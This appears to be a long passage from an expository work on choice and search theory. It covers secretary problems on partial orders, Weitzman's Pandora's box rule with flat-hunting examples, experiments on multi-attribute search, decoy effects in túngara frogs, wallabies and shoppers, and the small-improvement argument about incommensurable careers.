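In 1999 John Preater found a single rule that succeeds at least one time in eight on every partial order. Nicholas Georgiou and colleagues later showed that a slightly modified version succeeds at least one time in four. *Partially ordered secretaries* (Freij and Wästlund, 2010) raised the guarantee to 1/e, or about 37 per cent. No rule can guarantee more, because the partial orders include the classical problem, where 1/e is the limit.

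Their method gives each candidate a random number on arrival and uses the numbers to choose a provisional favourite. The employer starts with the lowest-numbered candidate, moves to the lowest-numbered person who is better than that one, and repeats this until nobody is better. If P is better than Q, neither can be ranked against R, and the numbers are 0.7 for P, 0.2 for Q and 0.4 for R, the employer starts at Q and moves to P, who becomes the favourite. If R had the lowest number, R would be the favourite. The employer hires nobody during the first 37 per cent of the time available, then hires the first candidate who becomes the favourite on arrival.

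The favourite among k candidates does not depend on their arrival order, so the latest arrival is the favourite with probability 1/k. In the classical problem, the latest arrival is the best so far with the same probability, and the rest of the proof closely follows the classical calculation.

An employer who knows the number k of undominated candidates can do better in many cases. Garrod and Morris (2011), in *The secretary problem on an unknown poset*, proved that such an employer can hire an undominated candidate with probability at least k^(−1/(k−1)), which is the limiting chance of hiring the best on at least one of k unrelated traits. With eight undominated candidates, this is 74 per cent. The proof requires that k is at least 2 and that no group of more than k candidates is mutually incomparable. They conjectured that the limit on group size is unnecessary. Kumar, Vattani and colleagues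 (2011), in *Hiring a secretary from a poset*, gave a similar guarantee that requires knowing only k, and showed that it is nearly the best possible, even for an employer who knows the complete partial order.

The hardest cases involve separate pools, such as internal and external applicants, where the employer can rank candidates within each pool but not across them. Ramsey, Kuchta and colleagues (2026), in *On a Secretary Problem with Two Equal-Sized Pools of Candidates*, calculated the best policy for hiring the top person of either pool. The policy succeeds 62 per cent of the time with four people in each pool, 54.6 per cent with ten and 50.05 per cent with 1,000. With pools of ten, when the employer has seen the same number from each, a candidate who is the best so far in their pool is worth hiring from the sixth onwards.

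For large k, the formula's chance of failure is about (ln k)/k, which matches the best fixed cutoff with two traits. The rising limit on risk does better because traits carry more information than a partial order alone. When candidates come from separate pools and the employer has seen equally many from each, every pool's current leader has the same chance of remaining its best. With traits, the employer can tell which undominated candidates are likely to be dominated by later arrivals.

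### An easier aim

The high success rates come partly from asking for less. Each extra trait makes it harder for one candidate to dominate another. Fill and Sun's formula gives these numbers for 1,000 candidates and unrelated traits:

| Traits | Expected number of undominated candidates |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |

One candidate dominates another by beating them on every trait. With 1,000 candidates and ten unrelated traits, an employer who hires the first applicant has about a three in four chance of choosing someone whom nobody dominates. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) finds that dominance disappears at about 2.9 ln n traits, where n is the number of candidates. For 1,000 candidates, that is 20 traits. One candidate beats another on all 20 with probability 1/2²⁰, and there are 999,000 ordered pairs of candidates, so the expected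 number of pairs in which the first dominates the second is just under one. With 30 traits, the chance that any candidate dominates another is about one in 1,000.

Even with two traits, undominated candidates differ widely. If an employer picks with equal probability from the undominated people among 1,000 candidates, the person hired is on average at the 87th percentile on each trait. The candidate with the highest total of the two percentiles is on average at the 98th on each. An employer who cares equally about skill and teamwork therefore loses a lot by treating all undominated candidates as equal successes, and loses more if the person hired is very strong on one trait and very weak on the other.

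Cristi and colleagues acknowledge that an employer may in fact strongly prefer one undominated candidate to another. Nogin (2008), in *Pareto set reducing problem*, goes further, calling the choice among undominated options the main problem in choosing on several criteria. On that view, the Pareto employer leaves the main problem unsolved.

Aiming to hire an undominated candidate avoids relying on weights that nobody can justify. Any candidate who ranks first under a score that rises with every trait is undominated, so hiring a dominated candidate is a mistake by anyone's priorities. Conversely, each undominated candidate ranks first under at least one such score. Success in the Pareto problem therefore means hiring someone who ranks first under some consistent set of priorities, though not necessarily the employer's.

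There can also be good reason to distrust an existing score. Salem and Gupta (2024), in *Secretary Problems with Biased Evaluations Using Partial Ordinal Information*, start from evidence that evaluators often score people from some groups unfairly, and replace the scores with a partial order that allows for this bias. For instance, if an evaluator may have scored one group up to five points too low, a candidate outside that group with a 72 is not necessarily better than a candidate in it with a 70. The employer relies only on comparisons that hold despite the possible bias.

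Cristi and colleagues suggest two changes that would make the aim more demanding. An employer who must hire someone could try to minimise the number of candidates who dominate that person, so that a near miss counts as better than a bad choice. An employer who can keep several candidates could build a shortlist during the search and choose from it once the job's priorities are clear. How long the shortlist must be is an open question, and choosing from it still requires some basis for comparison other than dominance.

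## Paying to inspect traits one at a time

In the hiring problems, interviews are free and show the employer how a candidate ranks on every trait. A flat hunter spends a train fare or a morning off work on each viewing, and knows only roughly what the viewing will reveal. The flat with the best expected score is then not always the best one to view first.

Suppose the hunter can already have a flat that scores 6. Another flat is equally likely to score 10, if its street is quiet, or 0, if it is not, and viewing it costs the equivalent of 1 point. The hunter should view it, even though it scores only 5 on average, or 4 after the cost. Half the time the hunter gets the 10, and otherwise can fall back on the 6. That averages 8, or 7 after the cost, which is better than taking the 6 without viewing.

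The hunter should skip the viewing only if the sure flat is good enough. Call its score r. The viewing helps only if the street is quiet, and the gain is then 10 − r, so the viewing is worth exactly its cost when

$$\frac{10 - r}{2} = 1$$

This gives r = 8, the unseen flat's reservation value. For any option with an uncertain score x and an inspection cost c, the reservation value solves

$$c = E[\max(x - r,\ 0)]$$

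The right-hand side is the average amount by which the option beats r, counting zero when it does not.

In the earlier flat search with a cost per look, one reservation value was enough because every further look had the same prospects. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, gave each option its own. His searcher, Pandora, faces closed boxes with different contents and different opening fees. She should always open the closed box with the highest reservation value, then stop and take her best find once it exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed. Weitzman proved that no other strategy does better on average.

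The reservation value can differ greatly from the average. These four flats each cost 1 to view:

| Score of the unseen flat | Average | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or 0, equally likely | 5 | 8 |
| 10 or 5, equally likely | 7.5 | 8 |
| 20 one time in four, otherwise 0 | 5 | 16 |
| 7 or 6, equally likely | 6.5 | 5.5 |

Raising the bad outcome from 0 to 5 makes no difference, because the hunter would still choose a sure 8 over a 5. The hunter views the long shot first because a good outcome there would end the search.

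Weitzman's example is a firm that can develop two production processes but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 one time in five, and otherwise nothing. Weitzman also allowed for interest and development time, but the best order is the same without them. After development costs, alpha alone is worth 62.5 on average and omega alone 28, but their reservation values are 70 and 140, so the firm should develop omega first. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains that a firm that starts with alpha should go on to omega whatever it finds, so it always pays for both. A firm that starts with omega can stop if omega succeeds, which saves alpha's cost of 15 one time in five. Starting with omega is therefore worth 78 on average, compared with 75 for starting with alpha.

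### Why one number is enough

In 2016 Robert Kleinberg and colleagues found a simple explanation of why the rule works. Suppose an investor pays the 1 point for viewing the flat that scores 10 or 0, and in return keeps any part of the score above 8 if the hunter takes the flat. The investor collects 2 half the time, so breaks even on average as long as the hunter always takes the flat when it scores 10. The hunter now views for free, but the flat is worth only 8 or 0 to the hunter. With the sure 6 to fall back on, the hunter gets 8 or 6, which averages 7, as before.

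Suppose there are several flats, each with its own investor. No investor can make a profit on average, so no strategy can earn the hunter more than the average of the best capped score. A hunter who follows Weitzman's rule earns exactly that much. The hunter always views the remaining flat with the highest reservation value, or cap, so if its score beats that cap, the hunter stops and takes it. Otherwise the hunter goes on until no unseen flat has a cap above the best score found.

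The argument assumes that the hunter can go back to any flat already viewed. If someone else would take the sure 6 in the meantime, the viewing would be worth only 4, and the hunter should take the 6. The argument also assumes that the options are independent. If noise on one street makes noise on nearby streets more likely, each viewing changes the reservation values of the other flats. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) says that little is known about the general problem when options are correlated.

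One payment must also reveal everything about an option. *Schedules and Prioritization* (2026) identifies this restriction as the one that produces reservation values. Finally, the searcher must inspect an option before taking it. Weitzman warned that his rule does not readily generalise, though he suspected something like it would be part of any good search policy.

The rule also requires more of the score than earlier stopping problems did, because the hunter has to weigh the cost of looking against the traits, as well as the traits against one another. The gambles that produce a cardinal score show how large the gaps between flats are, but not how many points a train fare is worth. If the hunter minded the trip four times as much, the reservation value of the flat that scores 10 or 0 would fall from 8 to 2, and the hunter should take the sure 6 without looking.

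### When the expected score is a good guide

The reservation value and the expected score put options in the same order when every option costs the same to inspect and is equally uncertain, because each reservation value then equals the expected score plus the same constant. Analytis, Kothiyal and Katsikopoulos (2014), in *Multi-attribute utility models as cognitive search engines*, use this case to connect scores built from visible traits with costly search. The searcher estimates each option's score from what is already known, inspects options in that order, and stops when inspecting another is not worth the cost.

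In one example, someone is choosing an album by a new band. She expects her enjoyment to be 0.3 times the album's average rating, with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5. The top-rated album turns out to be worth 1.87 to her. The next has a 33 per cent chance of being better, by 0.33 on average if it is, so the expected gain from listening to it is about 0.11. She listens because the cost is only 0.05, and finds that it is worth 2.27. The expected gain from listening to the third album is only 0.0005, so she stops.

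Analytis and colleagues then compared three ways of estimating the score on 12 data sets about products and industrial experiments, including wines, cheeses and computer processors. The first used fitted weights for all the traits, the second used equal weights, and the third used only the most informative trait. Quality ran from 0 to 1 in each data set. When an inspection cost an eighth of that range, the average results were 0.606, 0.594 and 0.561, in that order. When it cost about a thousandth, they were 0.912, 0.912 and 0.911. Poor weights matter less when inspections cost little, because the searcher soon inspects the good options anyway. This is somewhat reassuring for a flat hunter who cannot state exact weights, but only if a viewing reveals the flat's true score.

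### Traits in a fixed order

Weitzman's Pandora cannot take an unopened box, but people often accept options they have only partly inspected. Allowing this changes the rule even for the flat that scores 10 or 0. If the sure flat scores 1, viewing the other leads to 10 or 1, which averages 4.5 after the cost, while taking it unseen averages 5. The hunter should take the uncertain flat unseen if the sure score is below 2, view it first if the sure score is between 2 and 8, and take the sure flat if its score is above 8.

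Lim, Bearden and Smith (2006), in *Sequential Search with Multiattribute Options*, study a searcher who meets options one at a time and pays a fixed cost to learn each trait, in a set order. At any point, the searcher can take the current option, pay for its next trait, reject it for good, or stop searching and keep what they already have. The value function is separable, so each trait contributes its own amount, as in an additive score. They prove that the best policy is a set of thresholds.

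Suppose a flat's score is space plus quiet. Space is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and quiet is either 10 or 0 with equal chances. Learning each trait costs 1, and space comes first. The hunter's present home scores 9. One flat is left, and the hunter has learned that its space is s. The choices are worth

- **Take the flat now:** s + 5
- **Pay to learn quiet:** ½(s + 10) + ½ × 9 − 1
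- **Stay at home:** 9

The hunter should reject a flat if its size s is below 1, take it without checking the noise if s is above 7, and pay to find out how quiet it is only if s is between 1 and 7.

The hunter can expect 10.25 after costs from this last flat before learning anything about it. With two flats left, rejecting the current one is therefore worth 10.25 instead of 9, which raises both thresholds.

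| Flats left, including this one | Reject if space is below | Take without checking quiet if space is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 8.25 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 8.83 |

At each step the hunter needs only the flat's expected score, given what is known so far, and the value of moving on. The expected score is an ordinary score with an average filled in for the missing trait.

When the traits multiply, filling in the average for an unseen trait is not enough. Suppose the hunter's score is space times quiet and the present home scores 30. A flat with space s is worth 5s if quiet is unseen, but paying to learn quiet is worth 5s + 14, because the hunter can stay at home if the flat is noisy. The hunter should therefore never take a flat without checking quiet, however large it is, and should reject any flat with space below 3.2. The rule still uses a threshold, but only one. In *On the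 multi-attribute stopping problem with general value functions*, Smith, Lim and Bearden (2007) prove that a threshold rule remains best for a general class of scores.

Fixing the order also helps when earlier results change the odds for later ones. For boxes that a searcher must open in a fixed order, *Markovian Pandora's box* (2025) defines a generalised reservation value, the sure amount that makes the searcher indifferent between stopping and continuing optimally. This value depends on what the previous box contained, so the searcher has to update it during the search.

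### Choosing which trait to learn next

Someone comparing flats online can check the rent of one and the floor area of another, then come back to the first to check the noise. Sanjurjo (2017) studies this kind of search in *Search with Multiple Attributes*. Each option's value is the sum of its traits, one of which is known at the start. The searcher can learn any other trait of any option at a fixed cost, return to any option, and choose one at any time. The unknown traits are independent, and each is distributed symmetrically around its average.

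Sanjurjo proves that within one option, the searcher should start with the most variable trait, because it is the most likely to change the decision. With exactly two options, the searcher should inspect the most variable trait across both, even if it belongs to the option that is behind. Only the gap between the two matters, and raising one option's value changes the gap as much as lowering the other's by the same amount.

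A third option breaks this symmetry, because bad news about one rival does not help the leader against the other. For this case, Sanjurjo proposes a rule for which of two options to inspect first. The searcher should start with the one that has the higher expected value, provided that its unknown traits include all those still unknown for the other. He proves this for cases where only one option has several unknown traits. Numerical calculations support it for three options with two unknown traits each, a problem with 1,957 possible search paths. The rule does not determine whether to continue with a promising option that is mostly inspected or switch to a less promising one that is mostly unknown. It also does not determine when to stop.

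Weitzman's rule does not fill these gaps. Suppose flat P scores 10 or 0 and flat Q scores 11 or 4, all with even chances, and each costs 1 to view. Their reservation values are 8 and 9, so his rule would start with Q. If the hunter may also take a flat unseen, the best start depends on what else is available:

| Other flats available | Average if P is viewed first | Average if Q is viewed first | Best without viewing |
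|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.75 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| A sure 8 | 8.25 | 8.5 | 8 |

If P and Q are the only flats, a hunter who views P and finds a 0 can still take Q unseen, which is worth 7.5 on average. A hunter who views Q first loses that fallback. If a sure 8 is also available, the hunter would never take P or Q unseen, so Weitzman's order applies again.

The order of P and Q therefore depends on a third flat. No fixed number for each flat can produce both orders, even though every possible score and its probability are known. *Pricing Pandora's Boxes* (2026) has a similar example with three options, in which a buyer with nothing in hand should inspect a different option than a buyer who already has something worth 0.5. Sanjurjo knows of no reservation rule for any problem in which several options each have several unknown traits.

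### How people search

In Bearden and Connolly's experiment, people paid to see traits either as exact values or only as above or below a threshold. They tended to stop at the wrong time, but when the researchers fitted models of noisy choice, they found the decisions consistent with the best policies in both conditions. People who saw exact values did not simplify them into "acceptable" and "unacceptable", although the theory shows that this can work very well.

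In the flat example, suppose a hunter looking at the last flat learns only whether its space is above or below 7. The hunter should take the flat at once if its space is above 7 and check quiet if it is below. This strategy averages 10.225, compared with 10.25 for a hunter who learns the exact space and 10 for one who takes the flat without learning anything. *On Optimal Satisficing* (Bearden and Connolly, 2008) shows how to compute the best thresholds for such a searcher and how far the results can fall short.

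For a richer test, Sanjurjo reanalysed an experiment by Xavier Gabaix, David Laibson and colleagues, in which 390 Harvard undergraduates chose among eight options with ten traits each. Each option was a row on a screen, with its first trait always visible and the other nine in boxes that students opened one at a time. The traits became less variable from left to right. Students earned the sum of the traits in the row they chose. Their time was limited, so each look left less time for others.

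On average they opened 31 boxes per problem, and often in the wrong places:

- Of the looks that Sanjurjo's condition could judge, 49 per cent broke it. Choosing rows at random would have broken it 71 per cent of the time.
- When students stayed in a row, they should have switched to another 47 per cent of the time.
- When they switched rows, 55 per cent of the moves went to a worse row than another they could have chosen. They were influenced about as much by how close a row was on the screen as by its value.
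- In 31 per cent of problems, they did not choose the best row they had found.

The last error cost the most. The best row that students uncovered was worth 65.5 cents on average, close to the 66.1 cents that a simulated searcher reached by looking at random without breaking Sanjurjo's conditions. But students earned only 53.4 cents, because they found good rows and then picked others.

Sanjurjo suggests that the students searched in neat sequences to reduce the load on their memory. Finishing one row before moving to its neighbour leaves fewer partial sums to remember. Each box closed before the next one opened, so the design made forgetting more likely than it would be for a shopper with a notepad. The score was a sum, and the experimenters had told the students how the traits varied, so neither uncertain preferences nor unknown odds can explain the errors.

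### Partners and shoppers

Psychologists have used similar methods to study how people look for information about partners. In *Value-directed information search in partner choice*, Wang, Ma and He (2022) tracked the eyes of 106 Chinese students as they chose between pairs of dating profiles, each showing a photograph and a monthly income. Students were more likely to check a person's income after looking at an attractive face, and more likely to look at a person's face after seeing a high income. The effect of an attractive face was stronger in men.

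In a second experiment, 99 students chose among six profiles, with face, income and creativity hidden in boxes. They opened boxes 25 times per choice, and since there were only 18 boxes, they opened some more than once. About half the time, they opened a face. Attractive faces again led people to look further into the same profile.

This pattern can look like a threshold model of mate value, in which a candidate who fails on the first trait is rejected. But a weighted sum of all the traits predicted the students' choices much better than any single trait. Wang and colleagues conclude that people may search selectively and still let a good trait make up for a bad one. The flat example shows how someone can do both. The hunter rejects a very small flat without checking the noise, although quiet could add up to 10 points, because the check is unlikely to be worth its cost. However, the students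 were making imaginary choices and could not be turned down.

*A theory of information search in multi-attribute decisions* explains such patterns by assuming that people plan only one step ahead. They look next at the trait most likely to give decisive evidence in favour of its option, so they keep returning to options that started well. Sanjurjo doubts that such short-sighted planning explains his data, because it should have made the students search each row less deeply and switch more often than they did.

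Gardete and Hunter (2024) found in *Multiattribute Search* that online shoppers choose which traits to inspect, return to products to learn more, and often buy without seeing all the available information about the products they consider. Most models of shopping assume either that people decide in advance how many products to examine or that they examine products fully, one after another. Gardete and Hunter argue that the split between these two assumptions probably reflects coarse data and convenient methods. In their own model, shoppers learn about products gradually, and sellers who decide how to present the information mostly share the shoppers' interests.

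## Decoy calls and the choices of túngara frogs

A chooser who searches badly may still have one fixed score for each option. Choices between two options and among three can test this. If the scores are fixed, a chooser who prefers B to A and A to C should also prefer B to C, and adding C to a choice between A and B should not make them switch from B to A.

Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan, biologists at the University of Texas at Austin, ran both tests on female túngara frogs from Central America. In *Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs* (2015), they let each female choose between recorded male calls.

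### Three recorded calls

Each female sat in a dark, soundproof room while speakers played the calls. She chose by moving to a speaker, as she would approach a real male. The calls differed in voice and speed. Females generally prefer low, long calls and fast repetition. Lea and Ryan first measured the appeal of each trait separately with 78 females from the same population.

The researchers then combined the traits so that faster calls had less attractive voices. Call B came once a second in the least attractive voice, call A came every two seconds in a better voice, and call C came every four seconds in the best voice. No call was better than another on both traits, but C was so slow that females preferred both A and B to it. C served as the decoy, an inferior option added to see whether it changes the choice between the other two.

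Science News' *Decoy switches frogs' mating call preference* (2015) puts the number of females in the experiment at 80. The economist Paulo Natenzon tabulated the published responses in *Comment on "Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs"* (2015):

| Calls played | Chose B | Chose A | Chose C | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A and B | 63% | 37% | | 118 |
| Only A and C | | 84% | 16% | 90 |
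| Only B and C | 69% | | 31% | 90 |
| All three | 28% | 55% | 17% | 40 |
| All three, with C out of reach | 39% | 61% | | 79 |

In the last test, C came from a speaker on the ceiling, so the females could hear it but not go to it.

The majority preference between A and B reversed when C was playing, whether or not the females could reach C. C stayed unpopular, and the choices between pairs gave a consistent order of B, A, C. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Decoy calls unexpectedly change a frog's mate preference* (2015), the preference for B over A was statistically significant only in the version with the ceiling speaker, so that version gives the clearer reversal. UT Austin's *Froggy Went a Courtin'* reports that the decoy made females switch about a third of the time.

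The results also violate regularity, the condition that adding an option can never make an existing one more likely to be chosen. A's share rose from 37 to 55 per cent even though C took some of the responses. If the responses are independent, chance would produce a rise that large about one time in twenty, and the rise to 61 per cent with C on the ceiling about one time in a thousand.

### Are choices between pairs consistent?

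The pairwise choices pass the basic test of transitivity, but they do not fit the simplest kind of fixed score. Under that model, each call has a score and females make fewer mistakes when the gap between two scores is larger. B ranks above A, so females should choose B over C more often than they choose A over C. Instead, they chose A over C 84 per cent of the time and B over C only 69 per cent. A difference that large would arise by chance one to two times in a hundred.

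Evidence from other mating choices is mixed. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* found consistent preferences in a fish and describes an earlier test of túngara frogs as inconclusive. In her doctoral thesis, *Sexual selection in complex choruses*, Lea found that the frogs' preferences were not transitive among the most attractive calls.

The best-known evidence of circular choices in people comes from an experiment that Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Some students chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better chance when comparing the first and last. A person can do this by ignoring small differences in the odds but not large ones.

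Tversky picked eight of 18 students for the main experiment because they seemed likely to choose this way. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data and found a statistically clear violation for only one of the eight.

Researchers have since disagreed partly about what counts as a violation, because people often choose differently when they face the same pair again. In their commentary *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected to a brain-imaging study's home-made index of intransitivity and reclassified its participants by two established criteria.

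One of these criteria looks at majorities. If someone usually chooses X over Y and Y over Z, they should choose X over Z at least half the time. The other allows a person's ranking to change from one choice to the next, as long as each ranking is transitive. For three options, the chances of choosing one over another must then satisfy

$$P_{XY} + P_{YZ} - P_{XZ} \le 1$$

for every way of labelling them. Suppose someone is equally likely to have the ranking XYZ, YZX or ZXY in mind. They choose X over Y two-thirds of the time and Y over Z two-thirds of the time, but X over Z only one-third of the time. The majorities form a circle, yet the sum above is exactly 1, so the person passes the second criterion.

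The frogs' pair choices meet both criteria. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* reports that violations of transitivity are relatively scarce in human and animal data. But a chooser whose scores change from one moment to the next may also meet the second criterion, so meeting it is weak evidence for a fixed score.

### Decoys in human choice

Psychologists and marketing researchers had found decoy effects in people long before the frog experiment. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed that adding a decoy to a choice between two options can make people more likely to choose one of them, if that option dominates the decoy and the other does not. This is called the attraction effect.

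*Deviations of rational choice* describes an example by Itamar Simonson and Tversky. When people could choose between six dollars and a nice pen, 36 per cent chose the pen. When they could also choose a plain pen, 2 per cent did, and the nice pen's share rose to 46 per cent. This violates regularity, although the money remained the most popular choice.

Later researchers found the effect harder to reproduce with realistic products. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, suggested that it may be confined to descriptions that give every trait as a number, such as a toaster oven rated 7.2 for durability. It usually disappeared when people tasted a drink or judged a hotel room from a photograph.

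Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect needs certain conditions, for example that people have no strong prior preference and can see that the decoy is worse. In 2021 Anna Trendl and colleagues met those conditions in choices between films and still found an effect of zero.

Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, suggest that many decoys fail because both options beat them. When people judged the size of shapes, stars designed to make the decoy clearly worse than the target but hard to tell from the competitor produced an attraction effect, while rectangles in the same triangular layout did not. The frogs' decoy had some of this asymmetry, since A beat it more decisively than B did.

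Decoys seem to have only a small effect in ordinary shopping. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases by 755,158 customers of a British grocery chain. They looked at pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and the other better rated. When one of the pair was both cheaper and better than the average of the other wines on offer, its share of the pair's sales rose by one or two percentage points. The effect was much weaker among frequent buyers.

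The team inferred what was on the shelves from what other customers bought that day, so a wine that nobody bought was missing from the data. The wines were also not assigned to shops at random, and shops that stock more poor wines may attract different customers.

### Wallabies and the missing food

In *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, Jarvis, Banks and colleagues (2026) left food for wild swamp wallabies in an Australian national park. Two foods were about equally popular, and a third was better than both. In one treatment, the researchers covered the better food with mesh so that the wallabies could smell it but not eat it.

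The covered food did not significantly change the overall split of choices between the other two foods. When the researchers compared visits to the same feeding spots, wallabies that had taken the food more like the covered one were more likely to switch than those that had taken the other. This is weak evidence of a decoy effect, because a steady preference could produce the same pattern. If wallabies had a 65 per cent chance of choosing one food on every visit, those that had first taken the other food would switch 65 per cent of the time, while those that had first taken the preferred food would switch only 35 per cent of the time.

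When all three foods were available, wallabies chose the best food first in only 8 of 32 visits, although they preferred it to each of the others in pair tests before and after. If they chose it over each of the others 70 per cent of the time and the odds stayed the same with three foods, they should have chosen it first in 54 per cent of visits. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that a third food overloaded the animals, in which case their choices are weak evidence of how much they valued each food.

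### Explaining the frogs' reversal

Females may have no score at all and instead follow a simple rule. Lea suggests "avoid the extreme option". When all three calls play, A is in the middle on both voice and speed, so females following this rule would choose A. The rule doesn't apply to a choice between two calls, so females would need another way to choose B over A.

Another possibility is that females score each call relative to the others they can hear, perhaps by measuring each trait against its range among those calls. B's lead over A in speed is half a call per second, which is the whole range when only those two are playing. Adding C widens the range to three-quarters of a call per second, so the same lead counts for only two-thirds as much. C's better voice also widens the range for voice, which shrinks A's advantage there. A can overtake B only if C widens the range for speed proportionally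 more. The same kind of reversal is built into TOPSIS.

Ranks can also produce an attraction effect, much as extra applicants reversed the order of two job candidates when an employer added up ranks. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows this with a model in which the relevant traits stay the same. But adding up ranks does not explain the frogs' choices. Calls A, B and C rank in opposite orders on the two traits, so A and B tie with or without C.

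The explanation closest to the stopping models is a fixed score with random mistakes, but the usual version of it cannot be right. If each female adds a random error to each call's score and picks the highest total, A has to beat both B and C to win a three-way choice, which cannot be more likely than beating B alone. The same problem arises if females each have a fixed ranking but rank the calls differently.

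Natenzon (2016), in *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*, keeps the fixed score but changes how the mistakes arise. In his model, females have only a rough impression of each call, and similar calls are easier to compare because the errors in judging them largely cancel. The chance of choosing call i over call j is

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{p}{2}}\,\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{1-\sigma_{ij}}}\right)$$

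Here μ is a call's score, σ is the similarity of the two calls, from 0 to 1, p is the precision of the impressions, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. Natenzon estimated scores of 1.96 for B, 0.45 for A and −0.57 for C, so B's lead over C is about two and a half times A's. But the estimated similarity is 0.95 for A and C and 0 for B and C. Dividing each lead by √(1 − σ) gives 4.7 for A and 2.5 for B, which is why A beats C more reliably than B does.

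Similarity can also make it reasonable to choose A. Suppose a female can tell only that A is better than C and knows nothing about B. Three rankings remain possible: BAC, ABC and ACB. A is best in two of them, so she should choose A. She can draw this inference even if C is on the ceiling. Lea and Ryan had chosen the calls so that B was the favourite. In their laboratory, the inference therefore led females to the worse call, judged by their own pair choices, but it could help them in a chorus of males met by chance.

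Natenzon's model predicted that 60 per cent of females would choose A when C was out of reach, close to the actual 61 per cent. The best model with random errors or varied tastes predicted 48 per cent. He calculated that the data were at least 360 times more likely under his model. But his model has seven adjustable numbers and the table contains only six independent shares, so a good fit is not very surprising. In a stronger test, he left out the ceiling data and estimated the model from the rest, and it still predicted 61 per cent.

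That result is strong evidence against ordinary random errors, but weaker evidence against relative scoring or a simple rule, which Natenzon did not fit to the data. A different decoy could help distinguish these explanations. A decoy with A's speed and a voice slightly worse than A's but better than B's would not change the range of either trait, so scores based on the range would stay the same, but the inference from an easy comparison would still favour A.

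Another test would be to vary how long females listen. If they rely on the decoy because they know little about B, the decoy's effect should shrink as they listen longer. The weak effect among frequent wine buyers fits this explanation, but Devine and colleagues point out that these buyers may also be choosing out of habit.

Even a real reversal may do the chooser little harm. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* notes that most experiments use a target and competitor of about equal value, so either choice is about equally good. Nobody measured whether female frogs that chose B would have had more or healthier offspring.

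### When options come one at a time

In Lea and Ryan's tests, a female could hear all the calls before choosing one, but animals in the wild often meet possible mates one after another as well as together. *Comparative evaluation over time during mate choice in the green swordtail*, a study of a fish, warns that testing only simultaneous choices could bias the results. *Mate choice strategies in a spatially-explicit model environment* finds little direct evidence on whether female frogs compare several males and take the best or accept the first who meets a minimum standard. A female with a fixed standard would not be affected by decoys, because she would judge each male separately.

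The test with the call on the ceiling is the closest of these to a search without recall, because the call was known but unavailable, like a flat that someone else has taken. But the females could still hear the call while they chose, whereas a flat hunter has to remember the flat.

In a search, a decoy can affect only the decisions that come after it. Suppose a flat hunter thinks waiting is worth 5.5 and would normally score flat A at 5. Seeing a similar but slightly worse flat first might raise A's score to 6, so the hunter would take A and never see a later flat, B. The decoy would have ended the search early without reversing a preference between A and B.

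Seeing a poor flat can also end a search early by making the hunter less hopeful about the market, which lowers the value of waiting. This is ordinary learning, and it would make the hunter more willing to take either A or B. A decoy effect would make the hunter more willing to take A, which resembles the poor flat, but not B.

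## Two careers, neither better than the other

In the cases so far, a chooser who had no score might still have found one by measuring better, thinking harder or answering more questions about gambles. Some philosophers argue that for certain choices no score exists, even if the chooser knows everything about the options. Their usual example is a choice between careers, such as law and philosophy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, or law and playing the clarinet in Johan Gustafsson's *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016).

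### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a musician with a law degree can join a law firm or an orchestra. They know the pay, the hours and what daily life would be like in each job. After long thought, they judge neither job better, which might only mean that the jobs are equally good.

To test whether the two jobs are equally good, suppose the law firm offers another £500 a year, making the law job better than it was. If the original law job were exactly as good as the orchestra job, the improved one would have to be better than the orchestra job, just as anything heavier than one of two equal weights is heavier than the other. But the musician still judges neither job better. The original jobs were therefore not equally good, although neither was better.

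The philosopher Joseph Raz described this pattern in the 1980s as a mark of incommensurability. Ruth Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, calls the reasoning the small-improvement argument and uses accounting and skydiving as an example of two careers that are hard to compare.

If the argument is sound, no score can represent the musician's judgements, not even an ordinal one. The two original jobs would need the same score, because neither is better. The improved law job would need a higher score than the original law job, and so a higher score than the orchestra job, yet the musician does not judge it better than the orchestra job. Debreu's theorem does not guarantee a score here, because it assumes complete preferences.

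A large enough pay rise would settle the choice. The orchestra might be better if the law firm paid under £40,000 and worse if it paid over £90,000, with a range in between where neither job is better. People seem to have such ranges even for cheap things. In an experiment in *Choices Without Preferences* (2025), one group of students named the smallest sum they would take instead of a university mug, and another named the largest sum they would turn down for the mug. If everyone had an exact price in mind, the two averages should have matched, but they were $9.50 and $7.36. The choice was hypothetical, and the gap does not show whether the students had no exact price or just did not know it.

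### Incomparable, on a par, vague or unknown

Philosophers disagree about what the argument proves. Some take it at face value and call the two careers incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, so no comparison holds between them.

Chang thinks the careers are comparable, but by a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. Her chaining argument that they are comparable starts with a law job so badly paid that it is obviously worse than the orchestra, then raises the salary a pound at a time. Chang holds that a small change on one trait cannot turn two comparable options into incomparable ones. After enough steps, the salary reaches that of the original law job, so that job must be comparable with the orchestra too.

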